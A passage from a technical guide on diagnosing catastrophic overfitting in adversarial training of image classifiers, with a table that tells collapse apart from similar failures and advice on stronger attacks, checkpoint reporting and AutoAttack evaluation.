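3. **Judge a drop relative to the run's own best.** Pan counts a collapse when PGD-10 accuracy falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for three more, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. That rule could never apply to ViT-B on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8, where even PGD-2 training gave only 23% robust accuracy. Losing half of the best PGD-10 accuracy while FGSM accuracy holds steady would be a reasonable alarm, though nobody has calibrated it.
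4. **Identify the failure.** The three accuracies together separate a collapse from the problems that resemble it:

| Problem | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic overfitting | Often steady or rising, but may fall in transformers | High or rising | Falls suddenly on training and validation images |
| Robust overfitting | Usually steady or rising | Declines slowly on validation images | Declines slowly on validation images, rises on training images |
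| Divergence from exploding gradients | At the level of guessing | Same as clean | Same as clean |
| Suboptimal transfer | Low from the start, rises late or never | Low | Low, with no earlier peak |
| Training attack too weak | Steady | Well above PGD-10 | Level, but lower than with PGD training |

5. **Repeat a suspicious check with a stronger attack.** PGD-50 with several random starts on the same images can expose masking that PGD-10 misses. If the collapse is real, return to the last good checkpoint and continue with PGD-2, a smaller budget or a lower learning rate.
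6. **Report the best and last checkpoints for every seed.** Choose the best one on validation images, not test images, and publish the accuracy curves so that readers can tell a late collapse from a gradual decline.
7. **Run AutoAttack on both checkpoints.** If the full test set would take too long, 1,000 images are enough to expose a network with almost no real robustness.
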